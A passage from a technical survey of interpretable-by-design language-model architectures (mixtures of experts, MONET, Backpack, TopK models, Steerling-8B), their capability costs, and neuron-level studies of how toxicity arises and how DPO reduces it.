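The second change makes the router favor experts that would have few active neurons. Running every expert to count its active neurons would waste the computation that routing saves, so the router estimates their share. It treats an expert's input weights as random draws from normal distributions and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the inputs its neurons would receive. The expected share of active neurons is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0 for one expert and −1 for another, the estimates are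 50% and 16%, and the router favors the second.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on models that predict chess games in standard notation, because the neurons can be checked against the actual position on the board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron identifies each property of the board, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

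| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| With the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| With ReLU only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (both changes) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture improves on the dense model. ReLU accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction, and the new router adds little. Coverage is almost the same for MoE-X as for the ordinary mixture, so the best neuron for a typical property is hardly better. In the dense model, though, ReLU lowered both scores.

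The researchers also trained versions of MoE-X on ordinary text. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, a language model wrote a description based on passages that activated the neuron, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were about as accurate for the small MoE-X as for the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and more accurate for a larger MoE-X.

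### Building 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

MoE-X has only eight experts per layer, so people have to interpret its neurons one by one. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier design first released in December 2024, uses 262,144 experts in every layer to try to make each one small enough to name.

Storing that many experts separately takes a lot of memory. A previous design called PEER did so with experts of one neuron each. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, a million such experts need about 4.3 billion weights in a single layer. MONET instead stores 512 bottom parts, which read from the hidden state, and 512 top parts, which write to it. Any bottom part can combine with any top part to make an expert:

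$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, f(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

The bottom part $U_i$ and the function $f$ turn the hidden state into the activations of a few neurons, and the top part $V_j$ turns these into a vector that is added to the residual stream. The vectors $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned constants. Each pairing of a bottom part with a top part makes one expert, so 512 of each make $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts.

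In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons, so each part has $16 \times 2{,}048 = 32{,}768$ weights. The 1,024 parts take about 34 million weights per layer, whereas storing the same number of experts separately would take 17 billion.

The router scores bottom and top parts separately, and an expert's weight is the product of the weights of its two parts. Suppose it gives two of three bottom parts weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and two of three top parts 0.7 and 0.3:

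| | Top A (0.7) | Top B (0.3) | Top C (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 1 (0.9) | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Bottom 2 (0.1) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Bottom 3 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model never has to assemble these experts. Leaving out the constants, the sum over all pairs splits into two smaller sums:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\, g'_j\, V_j f(U_i x) = \Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i f(U_i x)\Big)$$

This makes MONET practical, but it also means the experts are not independent. In the example, the router can't use 1A and 2B without also using 1B and 2A. MONET lessens the problem by running several routers side by side (eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model) and adding their results, so one can select 1A while another selects 2B. A second version of MONET splits each expert into left and right halves instead of bottom and top, and its router weights are products in the same way.

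Park and colleagues trained the models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{amb}}$$

The first term rewards good prediction of the next token. The second penalises uneven use of the parts. The third is 1 minus the largest router weight, averaged over both kinds of part, so it encourages the router to concentrate its weight on one part of each kind. For the weights in the table, this term would be the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. None of the terms refers to meaning.

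Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield and colleagues introduced in 2025, also gets many units from few stored weights. In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe it as a sparse dictionary of specialised linear transformations, built by factorising one large array of weights into smaller ones. A linear unit is easier to analyse than a small MLP because its effect on a sum of inputs is the sum of its effects on each. Gao and colleagues warn that designs with so many units are more sensitive to routing problems during training and may leave some units underused.

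### Removing a subject

Park and colleagues tested what MONET's experts do by removing groups of them. They assigned an expert to an academic subject if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. Removing the biology experts cut the model's score on biology questions from 40.5% to 35.8%, while its scores on 13 other subjects fell by 0.4 points on average.

These results are hard to interpret because the model was not very good at the questions. Before the researchers removed anything, it scored 25.3% in mathematics, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

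A version trained on code gives much better evidence. Removing its Python experts cut the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts from 31.6% to 1.1%, while scores for five other languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. In one example, after the removal, the model continued a Python function in C-style code. The researchers used a similar method to remove experts associated with toxic text.

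The Python group contained 57,162 experts, or 3.6% of the total, and the biology group contained 39,551. Removing a group that size shows that the group matters more for one subject than for others, but it can't show that each expert in the group has one meaning.

### Adding up the senses of words

Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, use word senses as their units. The model learns several fixed vectors for each word in its vocabulary, intended to capture different aspects of the word's meaning. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors $v_i$ of the words so far, each multiplied by a weight $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the context and can't be negative. The logit of word $y$ is

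$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i$$

where $W_y$ contains the output weights for $y$.

This makes the effects of some edits easy to predict. Suppose the text is "The nurse said that", and one sense of "nurse" has a weight of 0.5. The dot product of its vector with the output weights is 3.0 for "she" and 1.0 for "he", so the sense adds 1.5 to the logit for "she" and 0.5 to the logit for "he". A researcher could change the vector so that both products are 2.0. The sense would then add 1.0 to each logit here, and equal amounts to both in any other sentence. The edit doesn't change the other terms, because the sense weights depend on the text and not on the sense vectors.

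Gao and colleagues report in their survey that later work applied the design to Chinese characters and fine-tuned selected sense vectors to change a model's behaviour in specific cases. They also note that a weighted sum may be too simple when meanings interact. The sum shows which senses favoured a word, but not why the attention mechanism gave them the weights it did. The formula also doesn't require each sense vector to have a single meaning. If a word has more uses than vectors, some vectors have to serve several uses.

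### Limiting what a hidden state can contain

Codebook features, also from 2023, restrict the hidden state. The model learns a list of vectors, the codebook, and replaces each hidden state with a combination of a few entries. If it uses entries 17, 203 and 911, later layers receive only what those three contain. Training combines the usual next-token loss with a penalty for reconstructing the original hidden state poorly. According to the survey, researchers have tried this only on fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

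Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, achieve a similar result with a smaller change to the transformer. Their units are the individual numbers in the hidden state, which they call neurons. In all but the last two layers, the model keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} f(x_i) & \text{if } x_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

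They set $k$ to 64, in hidden states of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, and introduced the restriction gradually over the first fifth of training.

A researcher can follow the same neuron through training and across layers without matching up separate dictionaries, which is an advantage over sparse autoencoders. Neuron 894 in one model responded selectively to the token "work". Early in training it did so only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all of them.

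Takahashi and colleagues steered the model by adding a constant to one neuron at every position, then let it continue "Once upon a time,". Raising the "science" neuron produced a story about scientists, raising the "number" neuron produced a nearly meaningless string of number words, and raising the "work" neuron produced text about a power plant and an engine. So a single neuron can strongly influence what the model writes. But the researchers give only a few examples and no success rate, and they looked for neurons that seemed selective and labelled them by hand.

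The broader evidence is a measure of how widely each neuron's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If $p_d$ is token $d$'s share of a neuron's average activation, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

The entropy was 6 to 7 in the TopK models and 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers of an ordinary model. An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 670 tokens, so the typical TopK neuron responds to far more than a single word.

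Much of this difference could also arise without the neurons becoming any more meaningful. When a model keeps 64 of 1,024 numbers, the average neuron is active only a sixteenth of the time. If each neuron responded to an arbitrary sixteenth of the vocabulary, its entropy would fall by about $\log 16 = 2.8$, which is roughly the observed drop. A second measure, semantic entropy, also fell, but it is low when all pairs of a neuron's main tokens are about equally similar, so it could also be low for tokens that are all equally unrelated.

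CoCoMix, from 2025, uses sparse autoencoders in pretraining. The model learns to predict an autoencoder's concepts along with the next token, and it inserts the predicted concepts, as vectors, among its hidden states. Because the concepts then affect everything the model computes from those states, they could be useful for controlling the text. But their quality depends on the autoencoder. If it has missed a concept or merged two, training on its output won't necessarily correct the mistake.

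### Does a separate unit have a single meaning?

The most extensive evidence comes from ordinary mixtures of experts, which nobody designed to be interpretable. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with dense MLP layers in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, they searched each model for the single neuron that best identified it. The best neurons in the experts often identified their concepts almost perfectly, while those in dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed when a probe could use up to 64 neurons.

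Size doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token also tended to score higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

The comparison may overstate how clear the experts' neurons are, because some of that apparent clarity may come from the router. The researchers tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, because they wanted to measure what the expert itself represents. They acknowledge that the router has already done some coarse filtering. If nine in ten of those tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. Sparser routing also leaves fewer tokens for each test and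 more experts to choose the best from, and both make a high score by luck more likely.

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 passages where it had the largest effect on the residual stream. To test each description, a second language model used it to distinguish passages where that expert was active from passages where others were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

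This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found no OLMoE expert that passed their test for specialising in a subject. They took this as a sign that OLMoE's experts mix many meanings. But an expert that closes LaTeX brackets would be about as active in mathematics as in physics, so it would fail their test despite having a very narrow job. Similar activity across subjects is therefore weak evidence that an expert mixes many meanings.

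Herbst and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions predict what an expert contributes. They wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts and measured how much each expert directly raised the score of the expected next word. The expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer, but OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so this mainly shows that the router selected the right expert. In sentences written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80% of the time. The researchers didn't switch the experts off to see whether the prediction changed. They don't claim that each expert has only one meaning, and they allow that several experts may share a concept.

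The evidence from MONET's experts is mixed. One responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" and another to "Bay" in "Bay Area", so they distinguish two meanings of the same token. But an expert that Park and colleagues list under biology responds to "tort" in "tortoise", "tortured" and "tortilla", which share only their spelling. MONET also did worse than the dense model in Yang and colleagues' chess tests, where its better version scored 0.312 for coverage and 0.528 for reconstruction. They suspect this is because its experts can't operate independently. The models were small, and MONET competes with Yang and colleagues' own design, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding experts always makes them clearer.

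The forum post *Interpretable by Construction* describes an attempt to build on MONET and PEER using many tiny experts. It reports that groups of experts specialise without supervision in areas such as code or biomedical text, but that giving each expert a single meaning is still a goal. The post adds that knowing what activates an expert is not the same as knowing what it computes.

A commenter on the post explains how sparse units could still have hidden meanings. For example, unit 1 alone might mean "dog", unit 2 alone "cat", and both together "bird". Each unit is rarely active and looks easy to name if one examines only texts where it is active alone. But switching off unit 1 to remove "dog" would also change every "bird" to "cat". This is superposition again, and the commenter warns that training for better prediction encourages it.

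The author's model can use up to 12 experts per layer for each token, so many such combinations are possible. The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies predict. This could find suspicious pairs, but two experts for "France" and "wine" would also often be active together, even if each had only one meaning. To tell the cases apart, one would have to test whether later layers treat the pair as a third concept or as France and wine.

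## What does interpretability by design cost in capability?

Sparse connections, concept layers and specialised experts restrict how a model computes, so such models should predict text less well than ordinary ones. Two groups have measured this loss, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI find that weight-sparse models lose capability as their circuits get smaller, and they doubt that such models will ever match frontier models. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report that a concept layer reduces capability by a small, fixed amount and that interpretability improves as models grow.

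### Why sparse training is so expensive

Gao and colleagues measure capability by loss on Python code and interpretability by circuit size. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improves both, because the wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more ways to arrange them.

However, the extra width requires much more compute. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion positions in its matrices, and an ordinary training program processes all of them. This helps explain why a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability.

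A program that skipped the zeros would have far less arithmetic to do, but current chips can't skip them efficiently. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. A block can hold as many as 32,768 numbers (128 by 256). If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, each block that size contains about 33 of them. Hardly any block is empty, so the chip has to load and multiply all the blocks, including their zeros.

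The slower units can handle nonzero weights one at a time, but Gao and colleagues found this faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. Their sparsest models meet that condition, but the method speeds up only part of training. Training also has to compute a change for every zero weight, since any of them might grow large enough to be used again. The optimiser also stores running averages for all the weights, and discarding most of these averages made training worse.

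Gao and colleagues argue that even different chips would not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. Sparse models need wiring that can connect any stored weight to any arithmetic unit, and a chip for dense models can use that space for more arithmetic units. They still see considerable room for improvement, partly because some of the inefficiency comes from their own training method, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

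Gao and colleagues have so far kept circuits readable only in models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their forum announcement, they say they will probably never be able to pretrain a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

### Comparing models at equal compute

To measure how much a concept layer reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without one on the same data. They did this for autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right, and for diffusion models like Steerling-8B.

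A fair comparison gives both designs the same compute and lets each use it in the best way. For example, $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations would train an ordinary model with 400 million parameters on about 29 billion tokens, or one with 1.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion. The smaller model might lack capacity, while the larger one might see too little text. The researchers therefore trained four to six sizes of model at each budget and fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size. The lowest point of the parabola estimates the best loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ that the design can reach with compute $C$. They did this at four budgets for each design and fitted a power law to the four lowest points:

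$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative exponent $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as compute increases.

| Type of model | $\alpha$ without concepts | $\alpha$ with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

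Madsen and colleagues call these differences a small, fixed offset in the exponents, but in their June 2026 summary they describe two lines with the same slope and a small constant gap. These descriptions don't quite agree, because a difference in exponents makes the gap change with scale. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

The researchers don't draw that conclusion because they think using the same size of concept library in every model makes the slope too steep. In the smallest model, the concept module raises the total from 9.2 million parameters to 82.8 million. A model with most of its parameters devoted to concepts does unusually badly for its size, which exaggerates the improvement as the transformer grows.

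The sweep is good evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, at least over the range it covers. But that range is narrower than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues give. Their budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for ordinary models and from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ for models with concepts. Together, the two ranges span about 1.7 orders of magnitude and overlap for only one.

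They also give no figure for the gap in loss, so it is hard to judge how small the drop in capability is. Loss falls so slowly with compute that even small gaps matter. With an exponent of −0.060, making up a 1% gap in loss takes about 18% more compute, and making up a 5% gap takes more than double the original compute.

Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest compute budget for a concept model in the sweep. A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61, while the simple power law predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. Developers can therefore use small trials to plan a large concept model if they choose the right formula. To measure how much the concept module reduces capability, they would still need to train a second model of the same size on the same data without the module.

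### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling's base model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
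| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 60.0 |

The six peers average 57.8, so Steerling is 6.2 points, or about 11%, behind. That is respectable for a model trained on less compute than any of them, although all six date from 2023 to early 2025 and are weak by current standards.

LLaDA is probably the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model. It used about twice as much compute and scored 10 points higher, mainly on general knowledge and mathematics. Steerling's training had problems in both areas that had little to do with concepts. Only about 100 billion of its 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. Late in pretraining, the training process also blanked out so much of each text that the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Training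 on a further 150 billion tokens repaired some of this, raising the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0 to 44.4.

The benchmark gap reflects differences in compute, data and training mistakes as well as interpretability, so it could overstate or understate how much capability is lost by making a model interpretable. Most of the peer models' scores also come from their own developers, and the test procedures may differ. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averages 33.6 on a partly different set of six benchmarks and five peers average 45.4.

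The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. It grows in proportion to the model's width, while the transformer grows faster, so Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share to fall below 1% at frontier scale. That estimate assumes a fixed number of concepts, but they also hope to reach millions. Each known concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers at Steerling's width, so a million concepts would take about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as the whole model has now. A larger set of concepts would need more compact storage.

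### How much of the model each design constrains

The two findings are compatible because the designs restrict very different amounts of computation. Weight sparsity applies to every matrix in the model. Steerling's concept module leaves the transformer layers dense and adds a single step after them. Its residual also carries any information that the concepts don't capture.

A concept layer also reduces capability when no information can bypass it. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible of four continuations, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

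This is hard to reconcile with an earlier Guide Labs post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which described a concept module without a residual and called interpretability a "fixed tax". It compared models with and without concepts at three sizes, and their accuracy curves almost overlapped. The earlier models may have differed from the later ones in other ways. The newer experiment directly compares versions with and without the residual, so it is better evidence about the residual.

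Some gains in readability seem to come without any loss of capability, such as those from teacher forcing, the use of correct concept labels during training. When Madsen and colleagues phased it out completely during pretraining, the match between concepts' names and the words those concepts promote stalled at about 2.6 out of 5. When they kept using it half the time, the match rose to about 3.7, with no difference in capability.

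### What the interpretability scores leave out

The two groups also measure interpretability differently. Gao and colleagues count the edges in a circuit, which doesn't show whether its nodes have clear meanings. A node's strength can also carry information beyond whether it is on or off. To test for this, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Circuits from sparser models had fewer edges but generally performed worse under this restriction, so two reasonable measures of interpretability moved in opposite directions.

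Guide Labs uses four scores, which measure concept detection, the independence of the known and unknown parts, the module's share of each prediction, and the match between concepts' names and the words they promote. All four improved with compute for both types of model. But the fitted curves explain only 49 to 75% of the variation between models, and the forecasts for Steerling depend on the formula. Steerling's independence loss, where lower is better, was 1.55. That is better than the 2.16 predicted by a fit based on compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a fit with separate terms for parameters and tokens, which matched the small models more closely. The trend in concept detection also depends on the measure, as Ismail and colleagues had found it flat across model sizes using AUC instead of a loss.

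None of the four scores measures the layers below the concept module, which could become harder to understand while the scores improve. The scores also can't show how much more interpretable Steerling is than an ordinary model, which has no concept module to score. Counting circuit edges would allow that comparison, but Steerling's transformer would probably do no better than an ordinary one on that measure, because its weights are just as dense.

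More training data affects the two approaches differently. Madsen and colleagues found that concepts' names match their words better when models are trained on more text. Gao and colleagues found that more text lowers the loss of weight-sparse models but generally makes their circuits larger.

### Assessments from outside Guide Labs

In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (August 2026), Barbiero described Steerling-8B as a "frontier interpretable language model". Barbiero works at IBM Research and had commented on a draft of the Guide Labs report. Given Steerling-8B's benchmark scores, "frontier" can only mean that it is among the most capable interpretable models. The label is not evidence that the developers of the most capable models overall use such designs.

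Guide Labs itself ran the scaling sweep and the benchmark tests of Steerling. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the model independently, but to find out whether editing its concepts could correct mistakes in medical triage. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which described a hazard. Steerling detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, detected 65. The comparison is uneven because Qwen's developer had trained it to follow instructions, whereas the Steerling model that Guide Labs released in February 2026 was a base model.

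For the edits, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards. They tried several activation levels on 132 hazard cases written by a doctor. Switching the concepts off worked best, although one would expect raising them to help more. This corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Qwen, adding a direction found after training corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct detections.

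On this task, a post-hoc method in an ordinary model worked better than Steerling's built-in concepts. The test may understate what Steerling can do, because Basu and colleagues chose concepts by their activations rather than their names. They also overwrote activations in the concept module, whereas Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to directions added in earlier layers.

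## Where does toxic language come from inside a model?

Most research on the mechanisms of harmful content studies ordinary models with tools applied after training. This research began with toxic language, which a classifier can score automatically. The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 sentence openings from the web. Its "challenge" subset has 1,199 openings that tend to lead models to write very toxic continuations. To find the parts of a model that respond to toxicity, researchers often use the Jigsaw dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity.

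### Neurons that detect toxic text

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) looked for "expert neurons", whose activations distinguish toxic sentences from others. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences through a model and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each sentence, excluding neurons in the attention heads. They then scored each neuron by its AUC for ranking toxic sentences above non-toxic ones. A neuron that carries no information about toxicity should score about 0.5.

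Their method, AURA, multiplies the output of every neuron $m$ that scores above 0.5 by

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUC}_m - 0.5)$$

A neuron with an AUC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its output, and one with an AUC of 0.6 keeps 80%. Scaling neurons down this way lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.380 to 0.173. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.24 to 6.96, and its average score on five common-sense tests stayed at 0.572. Toxicity fell by only about a quarter in GPT2-XL. It halved in Falcon-7B, but that model lost 2.4 points on the common-sense tests.

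Damping worked better than switching neurons off in most models. Setting every neuron above 0.5 to zero in MPT-7B raised perplexity above 1,000. Zeroing a carefully chosen number of them did little damage but reduced toxicity by a factor of only 1.1. Mistral-7B was an exception, where zeroing the right number of neurons lowered toxicity to 0.103.

Damping random neurons in MPT-7B made the text less fluent and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the neurons with high scores matter as a group. Suau and colleagues call them "toxicity-generating neurons", but this term is too strong for any single neuron. A neuron can score high because it responds to a hostile tone in the text so far, without making any toxic word more likely. Half of the neurons that have nothing to do with toxicity should score above 0.5 by chance, but with 2,500 sentences, few of these would exceed 0.53, so AURA would reduce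 the output of most of them by no more than about 6%.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that parts of a model that are good for detecting toxicity can be poor places to intervene. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, they trained small decoders that translate activations from different parts of a model into predicted words. In an 8-billion-parameter model, five attention heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic signal that the decoders found in heads. The researchers then subtracted a toxicity direction at six types of location in the model. Editing the outputs of MLP layers reduced toxic text the most, even though those outputs showed the least toxicity. The inputs to MLP layers showed a lot of toxicity, but editing them made the text more toxic.

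Across the six types, the correlation between detected toxicity and the effect of editing was −0.43. With only six values, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't establish that detection is generally misleading, though the contrast between MLP inputs and outputs shows that it can be.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at what neurons write instead of what they respond to. Ignoring later layers and rescaling, an MLP neuron with activation $m_i$ and output weights $v_i$ changes the logit of word $w$ by

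$$m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

where $e_w$ is the word's vector in the unembedding. The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is the same for every prompt, so researchers can list the words a neuron promotes without running the model.

Lee and colleagues studied GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They first trained a linear probe on the last layer to classify Jigsaw comments by toxicity, with 94% accuracy. They then searched for the neurons whose output weights aligned most closely with the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted recognisable groups of words. One promoted swear words, another "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and a third sexual terms.

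To test these directions, the researchers subtracted them from the last hidden state while the model continued the challenge prompts. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's output weights lowered it to 0.305. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. This is good evidence that the directions influence toxic wording, but it doesn't show that one neuron normally causes a third of it, because the subtraction pushes the model away from toxic words even when that neuron is inactive.

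### What DPO changes

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. They made 24,576 pairs, each with one ordinary and one toxic continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, and its toxicity score fell to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the output weights that promote toxic words. Every set of weights in the model, including these, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction) with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons activated less strongly after DPO because the hidden states that reached them had shifted.

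Suppose the dot product of a toxic neuron's input weights and the hidden state is 2.0 before DPO training, so the neuron is active. If DPO adds an offset to the hidden state that contributes −2.5 to this product, the result is −0.5 and the neuron is nearly inactive. Its output weights would still promote the same words if something activated it.

The offset came from small changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative values instead of zero. Their output weights had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, so multiplying them by negative activations added to the offset. For example, if 1,000 neurons each had an activation of −0.1 and their output weights each moved by −0.01 along the offset's direction, together they would add 1.0. Lee and colleagues suspect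 that the changes are so small and widespread because DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point.

As a check, they altered seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model, and toxicity returned to 0.458, about the same as before DPO. The training had therefore not removed the model's ability to write toxic text.

This experiment is somewhat circular because the researchers used the same probe to steer GPT-2 into writing the toxic half of each training pair and later to choose the toxic neurons. DPO may therefore have affected those neurons more than it would have if the toxic text had come from another source.

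### A few neurons or most of them?

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) tested how much of the drop in toxicity comes from toxic neurons becoming less active. The researchers trained four models with DPO. Then, in each original model, they set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained the effect, this should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

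| Model | Original toxicity | 256 most toxic neurons set to DPO values | All neurons that became less toxic set to DPO values | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The change Lee and colleagues found is real, but it explains little of the reduction, especially outside the model they studied.

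Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to four groups of neurons. The groups differ in whether a neuron's output weights point towards or away from the toxicity probe, and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

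Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, so they may not correspond to four mechanisms. They make up 52 to 58% of all MLP neurons, or about 239,000 in Llama. The contributions of the remaining neurons rose, which partly cancelled the improvement and helps explain how the groups could outperform DPO.

The better evidence for a widespread effect comes from an edit that uses no information from DPO. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well. Tiny changes can therefore be enough to reduce toxicity if they affect most of the network's neurons.

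Both studies found that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the model able to produce toxic text. They disagree about how many neurons account for DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues add that if safety depends on small shifts throughout the network, a small disturbance almost anywhere might undo it.

### Many neurons, few directions

Deleting toxic neurons also has less effect than one might expect. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the 500 neurons whose output weights were closest to a toxicity probe. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They attribute this to other neurons, whose outputs can add up to the same toxic direction. A neuron with harmless output weights can also promote swear words when its activation is negative, because the minus sign reverses the direction of its output.

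Duan and colleagues therefore remove directions instead of neurons. Their method, GLOSS, compares the MLP outputs for toxic and non-toxic sentences at every layer, keeps the directions that most clearly promote words from a list of profanities, and combines them into one toxic subspace. It then edits the MLP weights so that they can't write to that subspace. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the edit turns a neuron's output weights $v$ into

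$$v' = v - PP^{\top}v$$

An earlier version, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), reports that the subspace generally occupies less than 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. A comparison with random subspaces of the same size supported a specific link between the extracted directions and toxicity. But applying the edit at every layer could seriously damage the model, so even a small subspace may carry other information.

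Many neurons write to the toxic directions, as one would expect with superposition. This would explain why subtracting one direction works so much better than silencing hundreds of neurons. The number of directions is less certain. When Yang and colleagues used three toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium instead of one, the same neuron could point towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, and their division of neurons into four groups no longer worked.

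### Removing toxic words but not knowledge of them

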